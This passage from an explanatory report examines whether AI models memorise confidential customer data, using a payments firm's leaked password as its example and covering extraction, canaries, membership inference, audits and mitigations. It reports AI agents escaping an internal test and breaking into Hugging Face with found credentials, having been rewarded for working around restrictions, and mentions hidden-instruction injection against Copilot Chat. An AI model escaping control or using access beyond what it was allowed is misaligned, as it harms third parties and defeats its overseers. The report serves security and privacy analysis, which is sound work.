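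In another test, the models saw the code just before where the fix belonged. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed piece of code verbatim in 32% of the tasks, and the other models did so in 12% to 21%. Some of these pieces may have been short enough to guess. All of these models are more than a year old.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of bad tests. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped because models had seen some of the answers in training.

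OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1. The model used this knowledge of how Django had developed without quoting any code.

OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, the function and, word for word, a comment above the changed lines. The questioning model could see the answers, but OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure it hadn't given too much away. The company does not report how many of the 500 tasks were affected.

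The names of files and functions seem to be especially useful to a model. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed how the projects looked without changing how they worked. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect, lowering the rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself in the three models tested that way, while rewording the bug reports made almost no difference.

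The models also took longer to navigate the code. They spent more than 80% of their extra steps searching and reading. In one Django task, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

New names might confuse a model even if it had never known the old ones. To check this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them with or without the changes. A modest drop could go unnoticed in a sample that small, but the number of steps rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on the old tasks. This suggests that the model had been relying on names it remembered in the old tasks.

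Newer models may depend less on remembering fixes. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data and measured how far success rates fell on tasks of medium difficulty. The fall shrank from 40% for models submitted in 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. The newer models may be good enough to fix the bugs without remembering the answers, so the smaller fall doesn't mean that they know less about Django.

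### Why a private code base is different

Django is close to the worst case for memorisation. Many copies of its code exist, and its documentation, release notes, tutorials and public discussions repeatedly describe the same parts in different words. People have also republished the benchmark's bug reports with their fixes. Wu and colleagues found more than 85% of the projects behind six common bug-fixing benchmarks in a single public collection of training code.

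The payments firm's code has none of this around it. If one developer pastes one file, the model sees a fragment of the system once, probably without an explanation of how it connects to the rest. Even among popular projects, o3's accuracy was about 20 points lower on those outside the benchmark. The model should retain far less from that fragment than from PyTorch, but these studies don't show how much less because they include no private projects.

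Regular use of a coding assistant would narrow the gap. If the firm's developers use personal accounts that allow training, the names of its main components could appear in thousands of requests over a year, next to code that shows what they do. This would still be much less material than the public record of Django, but it could resemble the kind of repetition that Meeus and colleagues linked to functional memorisation.

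An outsider would also usually lack the bug reports and real code that the researchers used. A model that has never seen the firm's code can still describe a plausible payments system, with a login service and a database arranged in the usual way.

### Business data without the names

A provider can de-identify business data before training on it by removing names, but this mainly protects individuals. In *Customer data for AI use*, the lawyer Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI supplier its manuals, troubleshooting guides and twenty years of equipment failure records. The supplier deletes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers. Its model can still learn that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a breakdown.

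Brown calls this a "knowledge leak". A competitor never sees the manufacturer's files, but the product it buys from the same supplier is better because of them. Combining many records can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in one. How a company categorizes its failures may also show what it has learned about them. If the manufacturer later makes the supplier delete the files, the model may keep what it learned from them.

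Brown's manufacturer is hypothetical, but Google has bought this kind of data from a real company, Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that shut down in May 2026. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported in August that Google had agreed to pay $10 million for the airline's business data and would use it to improve its products and AI models. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), the purchase includes about 30 million lines of code, along with algorithms and records of how the software was developed. It excludes the airline's 97.5 million passenger profiles. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) nevertheless lists booking and frequent-flyer information as part of the deal, which may mean records without the passengers' identities.

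The flight attendants' union objected that the deal protected customers much better than employees, whose emails were in the archive (Fortune, 2026). Google then agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records. It also accepted an independent review of the de-identified data and promised not to try to re-identify it. The union withdrew its objection, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

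These protections cover personal privacy. None of the terms Smalley describes would remove a weakness in the airline's software, or an email in which an engineer complains about one. This probably matters little for Spirit, which is defunct and has few running systems to break into. But the archive's estimated 100 million emails may well describe the systems of suppliers and partners that are still in business.

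A weakness is hard to exploit if the attacker can't tell which company has it. If a model learned only that some payments firm doesn't limit wrong guesses, an attacker would still have to try one firm after another, which they could have done without the model. A competitor, however, doesn't need to know which company a method came from, because a good way to predict breakdowns works in any factory. Removing names therefore protects a company better against break-ins than against the loss of its trade secrets.

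But this reply depends on how thoroughly the filter removes identifying details. If it misses the name of a server or an internal tool, and that name also appears in a job advertisement or a public error message, someone can use the name to link the rest of the text to the company.

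## How useful would such knowledge be to an attacker?

Most attackers would gain little from a fact that a model learned from a customer, because they can find working passwords in public code or steal them from developers' computers. The fact would be more useful to someone who has already chosen a target firm and can recognise a correct answer. In either case, it is useful only to the extent that it adds to what the attacker could have learned without the model.

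### The payments firm's three facts

An attacker could do the most damage with the database password, and it may keep working for years. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retests credentials that people have published on GitHub. Of those that worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) explains that teams put off changing credentials because doing so could interrupt a running service.

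Most passwords shared in a conversation would therefore still work months later, when a model trained on it is released. These figures cover only public code and credentials that GitGuardian could test. The payments firm may be more careful than the average GitHub user, but it has no reason to hurry to change the password if nobody has told it about the leak.

An outsider would still have to try the password to find out whether it was real, and couldn't do that if the database accepted connections only from inside the firm's network.

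The server name will probably stay the same for years, because renaming a server means changing every program that connects to it. But knowing the name doesn't give an attacker access. If the server is visible from the internet, an attacker can check that the name is real, and could probably have found it without the model. If the name is only used internally, the model may be the only source outside the firm, but an attacker can't confirm the name before getting into the network.

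The comment about the login service stays true until somebody rewrites the service. If customers log in through it on the firm's website, anyone can find out whether it limits wrong guesses, so the comment would save an intruder very little time. If only staff can reach the service, the information is harder to find elsewhere, but an intruder can't use it until they are inside the firm's network. A model could also invent the same comment about any login service, and it would be just as convincing.

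An outsider who can verify the server name or the comment could usually have discovered it anyway. But nobody could guess the password, and one successful login would confirm it.

### Easier places to look

In 2019, Meli and colleagues studied how developers accidentally publish credentials on GitHub. GitGuardian counted 11 million new secrets in public code in 2021 and 28,649,024 in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The 2025 total is about 78,000 a day, though not all of the secrets work. By comparison, the September 2026 study of API keys published six keys from commercial systems, all of which were already on GitHub.

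An attacker who doesn't care whom they rob will therefore do better with public code than with a chatbot. An attacker who wants the payments firm in particular can't count on finding its password there, but has other options, such as code servers and software registries that companies have accidentally left open to the internet. GitGuardian also found thousands of these, containing 80,000 credentials, 10,000 of them still valid, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

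GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also examined machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches victims through software they get from someone else. It found more than ten secrets on 44% of them and more than a hundred on 5%.

CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) describes another such attack, which put Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud credentials at risk. When the malware couldn't extract the stolen data, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. Willing's *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* (2026) reports that the cloud company Vercel discovered an intruder in its internal systems in April 2026, a breach connected to a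 third-party AI tool and compromised credentials.

Attackers can also steal training data before any model is trained on it. An attack through LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, exposed customer data and AI training information at the recruiting company Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

AI assistants may contribute more to leaks through the code they help write than through what they memorise. GitGuardian found that code changes co-written with Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as the average change on public GitHub. This doesn't prove that Claude Code caused the leaks, since its users may be less experienced or build more programs that need keys. But if an assistant leaves the payments firm's password in code that the developer then publishes, the password is public the same day.

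Much of what an intruder would like to know about a firm's systems is already public. Job advertisements name the databases a firm uses, and suppliers publish case studies about their customers. An intruder can learn something new from a model only if an employee has told an assistant a fact that isn't public. The comment probably contains such a fact, because firms rarely publish frank remarks about unfinished work.

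### Who could get at the fact

An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the assistant's answers. The assistant may refuse requests, and the provider may notice a suspicious series of them and close the account. The outsider also has to know what to ask.

*Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) measures how much that last problem matters. The researchers tested two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys from its training data. When they gave the models the code around a missing item, at most 0.63% of single attempts produced it. With ten attempts per item, the newer version succeeded 2.41% of the time. The researchers counted a plausible but wrong phone number as a failure.

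The models also received ordinary programming tasks, such as converting units, and at most 0.05% of single attempts revealed any sensitive item from the training data. In a product with millions of users, even that rate would mean many leaks. But someone who asked for help converting miles to kilometres most likely wouldn't notice a key in the answer, and would have little idea whose it was.

A rival payments company has the same kind of account but knows far more about the business. Its engineers could ask sensible questions about how such firms detect fraud and judge whether an answer was realistic. They would probably care more about methods than passwords, and they might not realise that the assistant's advice came from a competitor.

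An employee of the AI provider may be able to question a model without its usual safeguards. If the employee can also open stored conversations or the training data, they can read the configuration file directly, and the model adds nothing. The model becomes more useful once the provider has deleted the conversation, because the weights may then hold the only remaining trace of it. The model might also help an employee without access to customer data, although they would have the same trouble as anyone else telling real facts from invented ones.

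Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the provider can't log the questions or block the answers. The thief can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, which allows more powerful extraction methods, including Chen and Shokri's way of correcting nearly memorised passages. The provider can't take the model back, so a fact it revealed would remain exposed for as long as it stays true.

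A thief who stole the model's weights still wouldn't have the payments firm's file to check the model's answers against. A thief who could steal a leading AI company's weights might also be able to reach its stored conversations, which would be more useful against a particular customer. When a company publishes its weights, everyone gets the same technical advantages as the thief without breaking in.

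An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, could use a memorised fact directly, while the other attackers need the model to write it down for them. Even without a malicious user, an agent that pursued a difficult task too far could try a server name it had learned in training. The agent's owner and the payments firm might both mistake this for a lucky guess.

### Stronger models and small clues

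If AI agents can find weaknesses by themselves, they may not need facts remembered from customer interactions. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested three agents on compiled programs, the form in which computers run software, without giving the agents the source code that programmers write. The agents found the target flaw in most tasks, but their success rates for turning flaws into working break-ins were 64 to 79 percentage points lower.

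This is decent evidence that source code has become less important to an attacker who has the compiled program. But an outsider can't download the payments firm's login service, which runs on the firm's own servers. They can only send it requests and read the replies, so they would have less information than the agents in the test had.

Other results support the view that capable agents can do more with a small clue. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave agents different amounts of information about simulated targets. When the agents attacked websites, telling them which addresses were vulnerable raised their success rate over three attempts by about 12%, while more detailed hints added only about 3%. When they started inside a network, a map of it was not enough for reliable success, and hints about particular weaknesses helped more.

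By that measure, the comment about the login service would be more useful than the server name, which reveals only a small part of the firm's systems. The hints in the test were reliable, though, and a model's memory of the payments firm may not be. Stronger agents would partly solve this problem for an attacker, because they could check fifty doubtful facts about a firm when a person would soon tire of the task.

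Organisations that publish their source code are having a similar argument. The scheduling company Cal.com closed its code in 2026 after five years as an open-source business. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet compared publishing code to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault", arguing that AI can now scan all of it for weaknesses. NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, made its repositories private by default from 11 May 2026. Open Source For You's *Open Source Policy Reversal At NHS England Amid AI Driven Security Push* reported fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could infer sensitive details of NHS England's systems from the code.

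*NHS Goes to War Against Open Source* (shkspr.mobi, 2026) objected that this came too late, because models had probably already retained copies of the repositories, and that AI tools work just as well on closed software. The first objection is overstated, since a model can know a lot about the NHS's public code without retaining a copy. *CyberBinGym* gives some support to the second, at least where the attacker can get the compiled program.

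British government guidance published that month, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, takes a position between the two. It attributes the risk mainly to weaknesses that organisations can't fix quickly. Publishing code doesn't create those weaknesses, but it can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty", and AI may increase this effect. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) found no evidence that NHS England's closures had taken any meaningful advantage away from attackers. NHS England had not published an analysis of the threat, so there was little evidence to assess.

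If a whole published code base gives attackers only a modest advantage, a few partly memorized facts should usually give them less. The comparison is imperfect because developers who expect strangers to read their code try to leave out passwords and candid remarks about missing protections, whereas the payments firm's file contained both.

Better agents will probably change the value of each of the three facts differently. Even a very capable agent can't work out a long random password, so a memorised one would remain just as valuable. The comment would lose most of its value if the login page is public, because a good agent would test the page anyway. The server name might become slightly more valuable, since an agent that gets into the network could use it to decide where to look first.

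### Has this ever happened?

There is no publicly documented attack in which a model's training on a customer's interactions helped someone against that customer. The most similar incidents worked in other ways. For example, OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) describes a flaw that let private source code leak through images. The attack used hidden instructions to misuse the assistant's access to information already in its context, so it didn't require a model trained on the code.

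In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, without any OpenAI employee directing them, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, and the agents combined these with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's account of the break-in does not mention private knowledge of Hugging Face from training.

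Training played a part in the incident, but OpenAI describes that part as encouraging certain habits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that training had rewarded one of the models for probing its surroundings and looking for ways around restrictions, which may have made it more likely to do the same in the test. Such habits are a serious problem, but a model can have them without knowing any secrets about its target.

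Independent reviewers had limited scope to look into what the models had learned. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The training runs had started in May and June.

A real case would be very hard to recognise. Suppose an intruder logs in to the payments firm's database with the correct password. The firm's records would show the login but not where the intruder had learned the password. Investigators looking for the source might well find the same password in an internal repository, on a stolen laptop or in an old email. Any of these would be a more natural explanation than a chatbot, and the investigation would probably stop there.

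The firm might not know that its developer had used a personal account. The provider could search its training data for the password, but only if someone asked, and by then it might have deleted the original conversation. An attack that relied on the comment would be even harder to trace, because criminals constantly try large numbers of passwords on login pages, even without inside information.

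Even with detailed records, OpenAI took several days to connect its own models to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after it found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had saved and Hugging Face confirmed having already replaced two of them in response to the attack. If a model had supplied a password from memory, OpenAI might have had no such files to find.

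The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that no such attack has ever happened. It is somewhat better evidence that criminals don't depend on this method, since arrests, leaked messages or boasts would probably have revealed a widely used technique. Criminals have had little reason to try it, because tens of millions of new secrets appear in public code each year.

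## How can a model be checked for knowledge of one organisation?

The provider can check best, because it can search its training data for the organisation's files and then test whether the model retained anything from them. The organisation usually sees only the model's answers, which are poor evidence of what the model does or doesn't know. An outside evaluator can check as much as the provider allows.

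*The Poisoned Chalice* (Koohestani, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes three levels of access to a model. The payments firm's staff have black-box access, so they can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds the probability the model gives to each token, and white-box access adds the weights. None of these includes the training data, which most companies keep secret even when they publish a model's weights.

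### Searching the training data

The most direct check is for the provider to search everything it trained the model on for the payments firm's server name. If the name isn't there, the model can't have memorised it, although it could still guess it. If the search finds the configuration file, the provider can count how often each line occurs, which is a good clue to whether the model memorised that line.

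A search finds only what someone thinks to look for. The server name is easy to find because it is an exact string. The comment about the login service is harder to find because the provider may have reworded or shortened it before training. The provider could search for the password only if the firm revealed it, and at that point the firm might as well change it.

Outsiders can rarely run such a search. A provider's training data may include thousands of other customers' conversations, so the provider could hardly give the payments firm access even if it wanted to.

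The OLMo models are an exception, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published both the models and Dolma, the data it trained them on. Rabin and colleagues, at a separate research institute, could therefore check both. They searched for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys in about 90 million pieces of code from one release of Dolma and about 94 million from another.

The newer release took its code from a collection whose makers had filtered out personal information. It had 91% fewer pieces of code with email addresses and 65% fewer with secret keys. But it had 69% more phone numbers, and the researchers suspect that the makers had never filtered for them. They found this gap without querying a model.

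They then tested the model that Ai2 had trained on each release. They distinguished malicious disclosure, where an attacker already knows part of the training data, from unintentional disclosure, where someone only wanted help with ordinary code. Most earlier research had looked only at attackers.

With ten attempts per request, unintentional disclosure fell from 0.54% of cases in the older model to 0.1% in the newer one, while malicious disclosure rose by 29% but was still rare. Neither model revealed a secret key during ordinary programming tasks. But with the researchers' most effective method, the newer model revealed keys more often than the older one, even though its training data contained fewer.

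The rise in malicious disclosure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers drew the test items from each model's own training data, so they tested the two models on different items, and the newer model's set probably contained a larger share of phone numbers. Each detailed result also depends on at most a few dozen leaks from thousands of attempts. Still, the assessment shows that a provider can't assume a cleaner dataset has made every kind of leak rarer. Ai2 promptly acknowledged the findings and said it would plan improvements for later releases.

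Full access also let the researchers check the models' answers against the training data instead of searching GitHub for matches.

### Planting a canary

A provider can also test how readily its model memorises rare strings by planting canaries in the data before training. A canary is a made-up, unique string, so if the model later produces it, that shows the model memorised it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure called exposure for how strongly a model has memorised a canary.

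The tester writes a sentence with a blank in it and fills the blank with nine random digits. There are a billion ways to do this, and the tester puts one of them into the training data. After training, the tester works out the probability that the model gives to each of the billion versions and ranks them, with the most probable first. The exposure of the planted version, in bits, is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

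If training left no trace of the canary, its rank is a matter of luck. Half the time it will land in the top half of the list, so an unlearned canary typically has an exposure of about 1. High values are very unlikely to arise by chance:

| Rank among a billion | Exposure | Chance that an unlearned canary ranks this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | One in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | One in a million |
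| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | One in a thousand |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | One in two |

Exposure measures how much the model would help someone guess the secret. Without the model, a person who knew the rest of the sentence would need about half a billion guesses on average. If the canary has rank 1,000, the same person could follow the model's order and reach it on the thousandth guess, which might take seconds against a login service that doesn't limit wrong guesses.

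The same 19.9 bits would barely help an attacker guess the payments firm's database password if it has 16 random letters and digits. Its maximum exposure would be about 95 bits, so the attacker would still have some 50,000 billion billion possibilities to try. A provider therefore has to compare an exposure value with the maximum for that kind of secret.

A top rank doesn't mean the model will write the canary in an answer. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, with a small model trained on financial news, the canary ranked first out of a billion possible numbers. It was about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the model's most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2, so someone who had the model write its most likely digit at each step would not have seen the canary. The measure can detect a memory that ordinary use would miss,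 but only if the tester can see the model's probabilities.

The researchers also used canaries to test Smart Compose, which Google trained on the emails of millions of users to suggest how to finish a sentence in an email. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times and trained the model on a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries left no sign of memorisation. Even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only about 10, far too low for their extraction methods to succeed.

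By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary that appeared four times in its training data. Smart Compose was tiny by today's standards, so its reassuring result doesn't apply to current assistants. But the test does show that a company can run this check on customers' data before releasing a model.

Suppose the payments firm had put such a canary in its configuration file and nowhere else, and the canary later ranked first. The provider would almost certainly have trained on text from that file. This wouldn't show that the model had also memorised the password or the server name. A filter might have removed the password and left the canary, or the model might have memorised the canary but not the other strings.

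The firm would learn even less from a canary with a middling rank, because the provider might have left the file out, or trained on it without the model retaining the string. The firm would also struggle to work out the rank, because a chat assistant doesn't display the probabilities of a billion alternatives.

Providers can misread canaries too. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models to turn rough emails into formal ones. Each canary was an email with a random four-digit code. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure was 13.3 bits.

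In one experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, canaries that appeared twice in the training data had clearly raised exposure when other canaries appeared up to 64 times each. When every canary appeared only twice, exposure fell to the level of chance. A provider could therefore get a worrying or a reassuring result for the same canary, depending on how many copies of other canaries it had planted. Timing also mattered, as a canary with few copies near the end of training could leave a stronger trace than one with many copies earlier.

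Recall depended most on whether the model could see the code in the email it had to rewrite. When it could, it learned to copy the code and failed to recall it later, even after a great many repetitions. When the researchers hid the code in the input but kept it in the answer, the model had to learn it, and later recall could become reliable.

This may lower the risk for the payments firm, whose developer pasted in a file containing the password and got back a corrected version with the password still in it. The researchers' training counted only errors in the answer. If a provider trained on this exchange in the same way, the model could copy the password from the question, so it might retain much less of it than a typical canary test would suggest. That protection would disappear if the provider also trained the model to predict what users write, or removed the password from the question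 but missed it in the answer.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low risk in one canary test is not enough evidence of low risk in another. They recommend repeating the test with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with a different secret in its place.

### Testing whether a file was in the training data

A customer who didn't plant a canary might use membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher if the model trained on it. But models also assign a high probability to any predictable text, such as a standard software licence. Stronger versions therefore compare the model with reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

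Even strong membership inference tests work poorly on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and a billion parameters, on web text. They scored the test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

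When the researchers trained the models with one pass through the data, as developers of large models often do, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Ten passes raised it to 0.797 for one of the smaller models.

Of the 1,000 passages that the test ranked as most likely to be training data for a model with 140 million parameters, 713 really were. The task was easier than a customer's would be, because half of all the candidate passages were training data. If only one candidate in a hundred had been, the same strength of evidence would mean that about one in forty top-ranked passages was training data.

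The researchers also could not extract the passages that the test had identified correctly. Even with the first 50 tokens of the easiest of the 713 passages, someone would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. So even if the payments firm established that a provider had trained on its file, an outsider might have no practical way to extract it.

Koohestani tested membership inference on Java files with three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The AUC ranged from about 0.57 to 0.71. For StarCoder2-3B, the better of two methods scored 0.662 on exact training files and 0.661 on near-copies, so lightly editing a file doesn't hide it from the test. But companies often base internal code on public examples, so an internal file could score high because the model was trained on the public original.

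Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To convince a judge, the firm would have to show that its test rarely gives a false positive. That requires knowing how the model would have scored the file without training on it. The only sure way to find out is to retrain the model without the file, perhaps many times. The firm can't do that, and it would be extremely expensive for the provider.

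Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by comparing the suspect text with newer documents that can't have been in the model's training data. But newer documents also differ in other ways, such as the events they mention, and the model may score them differently for that reason alone. Another suggestion is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical counterexample in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included Wikipedia and reviews that mention him.

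The payments firm's server name could cause the same mistake if it appears in a public error message. The model would assign a higher probability to the real name than to an invented one, even if the provider had never trained on the firm's file.

This objection is about proof, but the firm can act on much weaker evidence. If its developer pasted a live password into a personal account, the firm should change the password regardless of the result of a membership test. The provider has little use for the test either, since it can search its own data. Membership inference is therefore mainly useful to researchers who train their own models and can check the results.

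Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound. The first is a random canary, because the tester knows exactly how likely each rank is by chance. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, but this would be hard to put in a configuration file, where changing a word can break the program. The third is extraction, provided the model produces a passage too long and unpredictable to be a coincidence. A long random password that the firm had never published could meet that standard, and the firm would recognise it at once.

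### How an audit can go wrong

An auditor can mistake a public fact for a leaked one. If a model correctly names the payments firm's database software, it may have learned the name from a job advertisement. If it correctly names a server, it may have guessed, because a name that consists of the firm's abbreviation, "db" and a number is easy to guess. The assistant could also have found either fact through a web search or in a file that someone had added to its context.

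To rule out these explanations, the auditor has to switch off search, check public sources and, ideally, ask the same questions of an earlier version of the model that wasn't trained on the firm's data. The study of functional memorisation made this comparison using earlier copies of the open models it tested. Outsiders rarely have a suitable earlier copy of a commercial assistant.

A model can also contain information that an audit fails to extract. It may refuse to answer, or nobody may have tried the right prompt, as with ChatGPT before the 2023 extraction study. A failed extraction therefore shows only that the methods the auditor tried didn't work.

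An audit can also miss a leak by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the model reveals a password in one answer out of a thousand, an auditor who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even 3,000 attempts without a leak would show only that the rate for that question is probably below one in a thousand. At that rate, a product with millions of users could still leak the password often if enough of them asked.

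More specific questions make silence less of a problem but make lucky answers more common. If an auditor asks whether the payments firm's login service limits failed login attempts, the question already contains most of the fact, and a model that knows nothing about the firm would be right half the time by answering yes or no at random. Open questions avoid this, but the model may respond by describing login services in general, which doesn't show whether it knows anything about the firm.

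### What AI companies report

AI companies have published memorisation tests for some of their models. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite three reports from Google as examples. Google measured how well people could recover planted canaries from PaLM 2, and how often Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reproduced sampled training passages, exactly or approximately.

These tests measure memorisation in general and don't check for target-specific knowledge, meaning non-public facts about one identifiable organisation. The three reports date from 2023 and 2024, so they may not reflect what companies test for now.

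A general test is unlikely to include one firm's data. If a provider tested 10,000 passages chosen at random from a billion, the chance of including any particular passage would be one in 100,000. A low average rate of memorisation would reassure customers as a group, but the payments firm still wouldn't know whether the model had memorised its server name.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

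Independent evaluators could in principle look for those exceptions. The audits that providers advertise mostly cover procedures, so someone would have to examine the training data or the model. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators editorial independence.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, however, that in the negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside them might take trade secrets to rivals. The proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two AI companies at the same time.

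Some of this caution is reasonable, since an evaluator with access to training data could also leak it. But another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap is especially likely for customer data, because an evaluator can't explain what a model might have memorised without describing what the company trained it on.

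According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose when the cuts are large.

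Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't share everything relevant to safety with the public, and listed information about training as commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to examine such material privately and publish their conclusions.

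METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

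That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it isn't evidence about customers' data. But a public report on memorisation could have the same problem. Readers might learn that the evaluators were satisfied without learning which data they searched or how hard they tried to extract it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. That access matters when checking a model for knowledge of one organisation, because an evaluator who can only question the finished model is not much better placed than a customer.

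Even an evaluator with full access would have to search through other customers' conversations to find the payments firm's file, and those customers' contracts may limit who can read their data. The evaluator also couldn't publish a finding about the firm's server name without leaking it again. A private answer from the provider about the firm's data would help the firm more than a public report on the model.

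## What lowers the risk, and at what cost?

The surest protection is to keep customer data out of training, because a model can't memorise a file it never trained on. A provider that does train on customer data can clean it first, limit how much the model learns from any one piece of it, or try to block or erase secrets afterwards. None of these methods protects everything, and some make the model noticeably worse.

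### Before training

The payments firm could start by moving the database password out of the configuration file and into a separate, protected store, which the program would read when it starts. Many firms already do this. The developer could then paste the whole file into any assistant without revealing the password. Setting this up takes some work, and the file would still contain the server name and the colleague's comment.

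Opt-outs and business contracts can keep the whole file out of training, but they deprive the provider of useful data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) cites a GitHub figure that over 80% of contributions on the site come from private repositories. Most code models don't train on these, so they miss much of the code that programmers write at work.

If the provider does use the file, it can scan it for secrets first. In *Scrub It Out! Erasing Sensitive Memorization in Code Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a popular scanner on 5.3 million public Python files, and it flagged about 18% of them for things like email addresses, IP addresses and keys. A provider that discarded every flagged file would lose nearly a fifth of this data, so it makes more sense to blank out the flagged text and keep the rest.

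The 18% figure doesn't show how many of the alarms were real or how many secrets the scanner missed. This kind of scanner looks for text with a recognisable form, so it could miss the server name and the comment, as GitHub's filters could.

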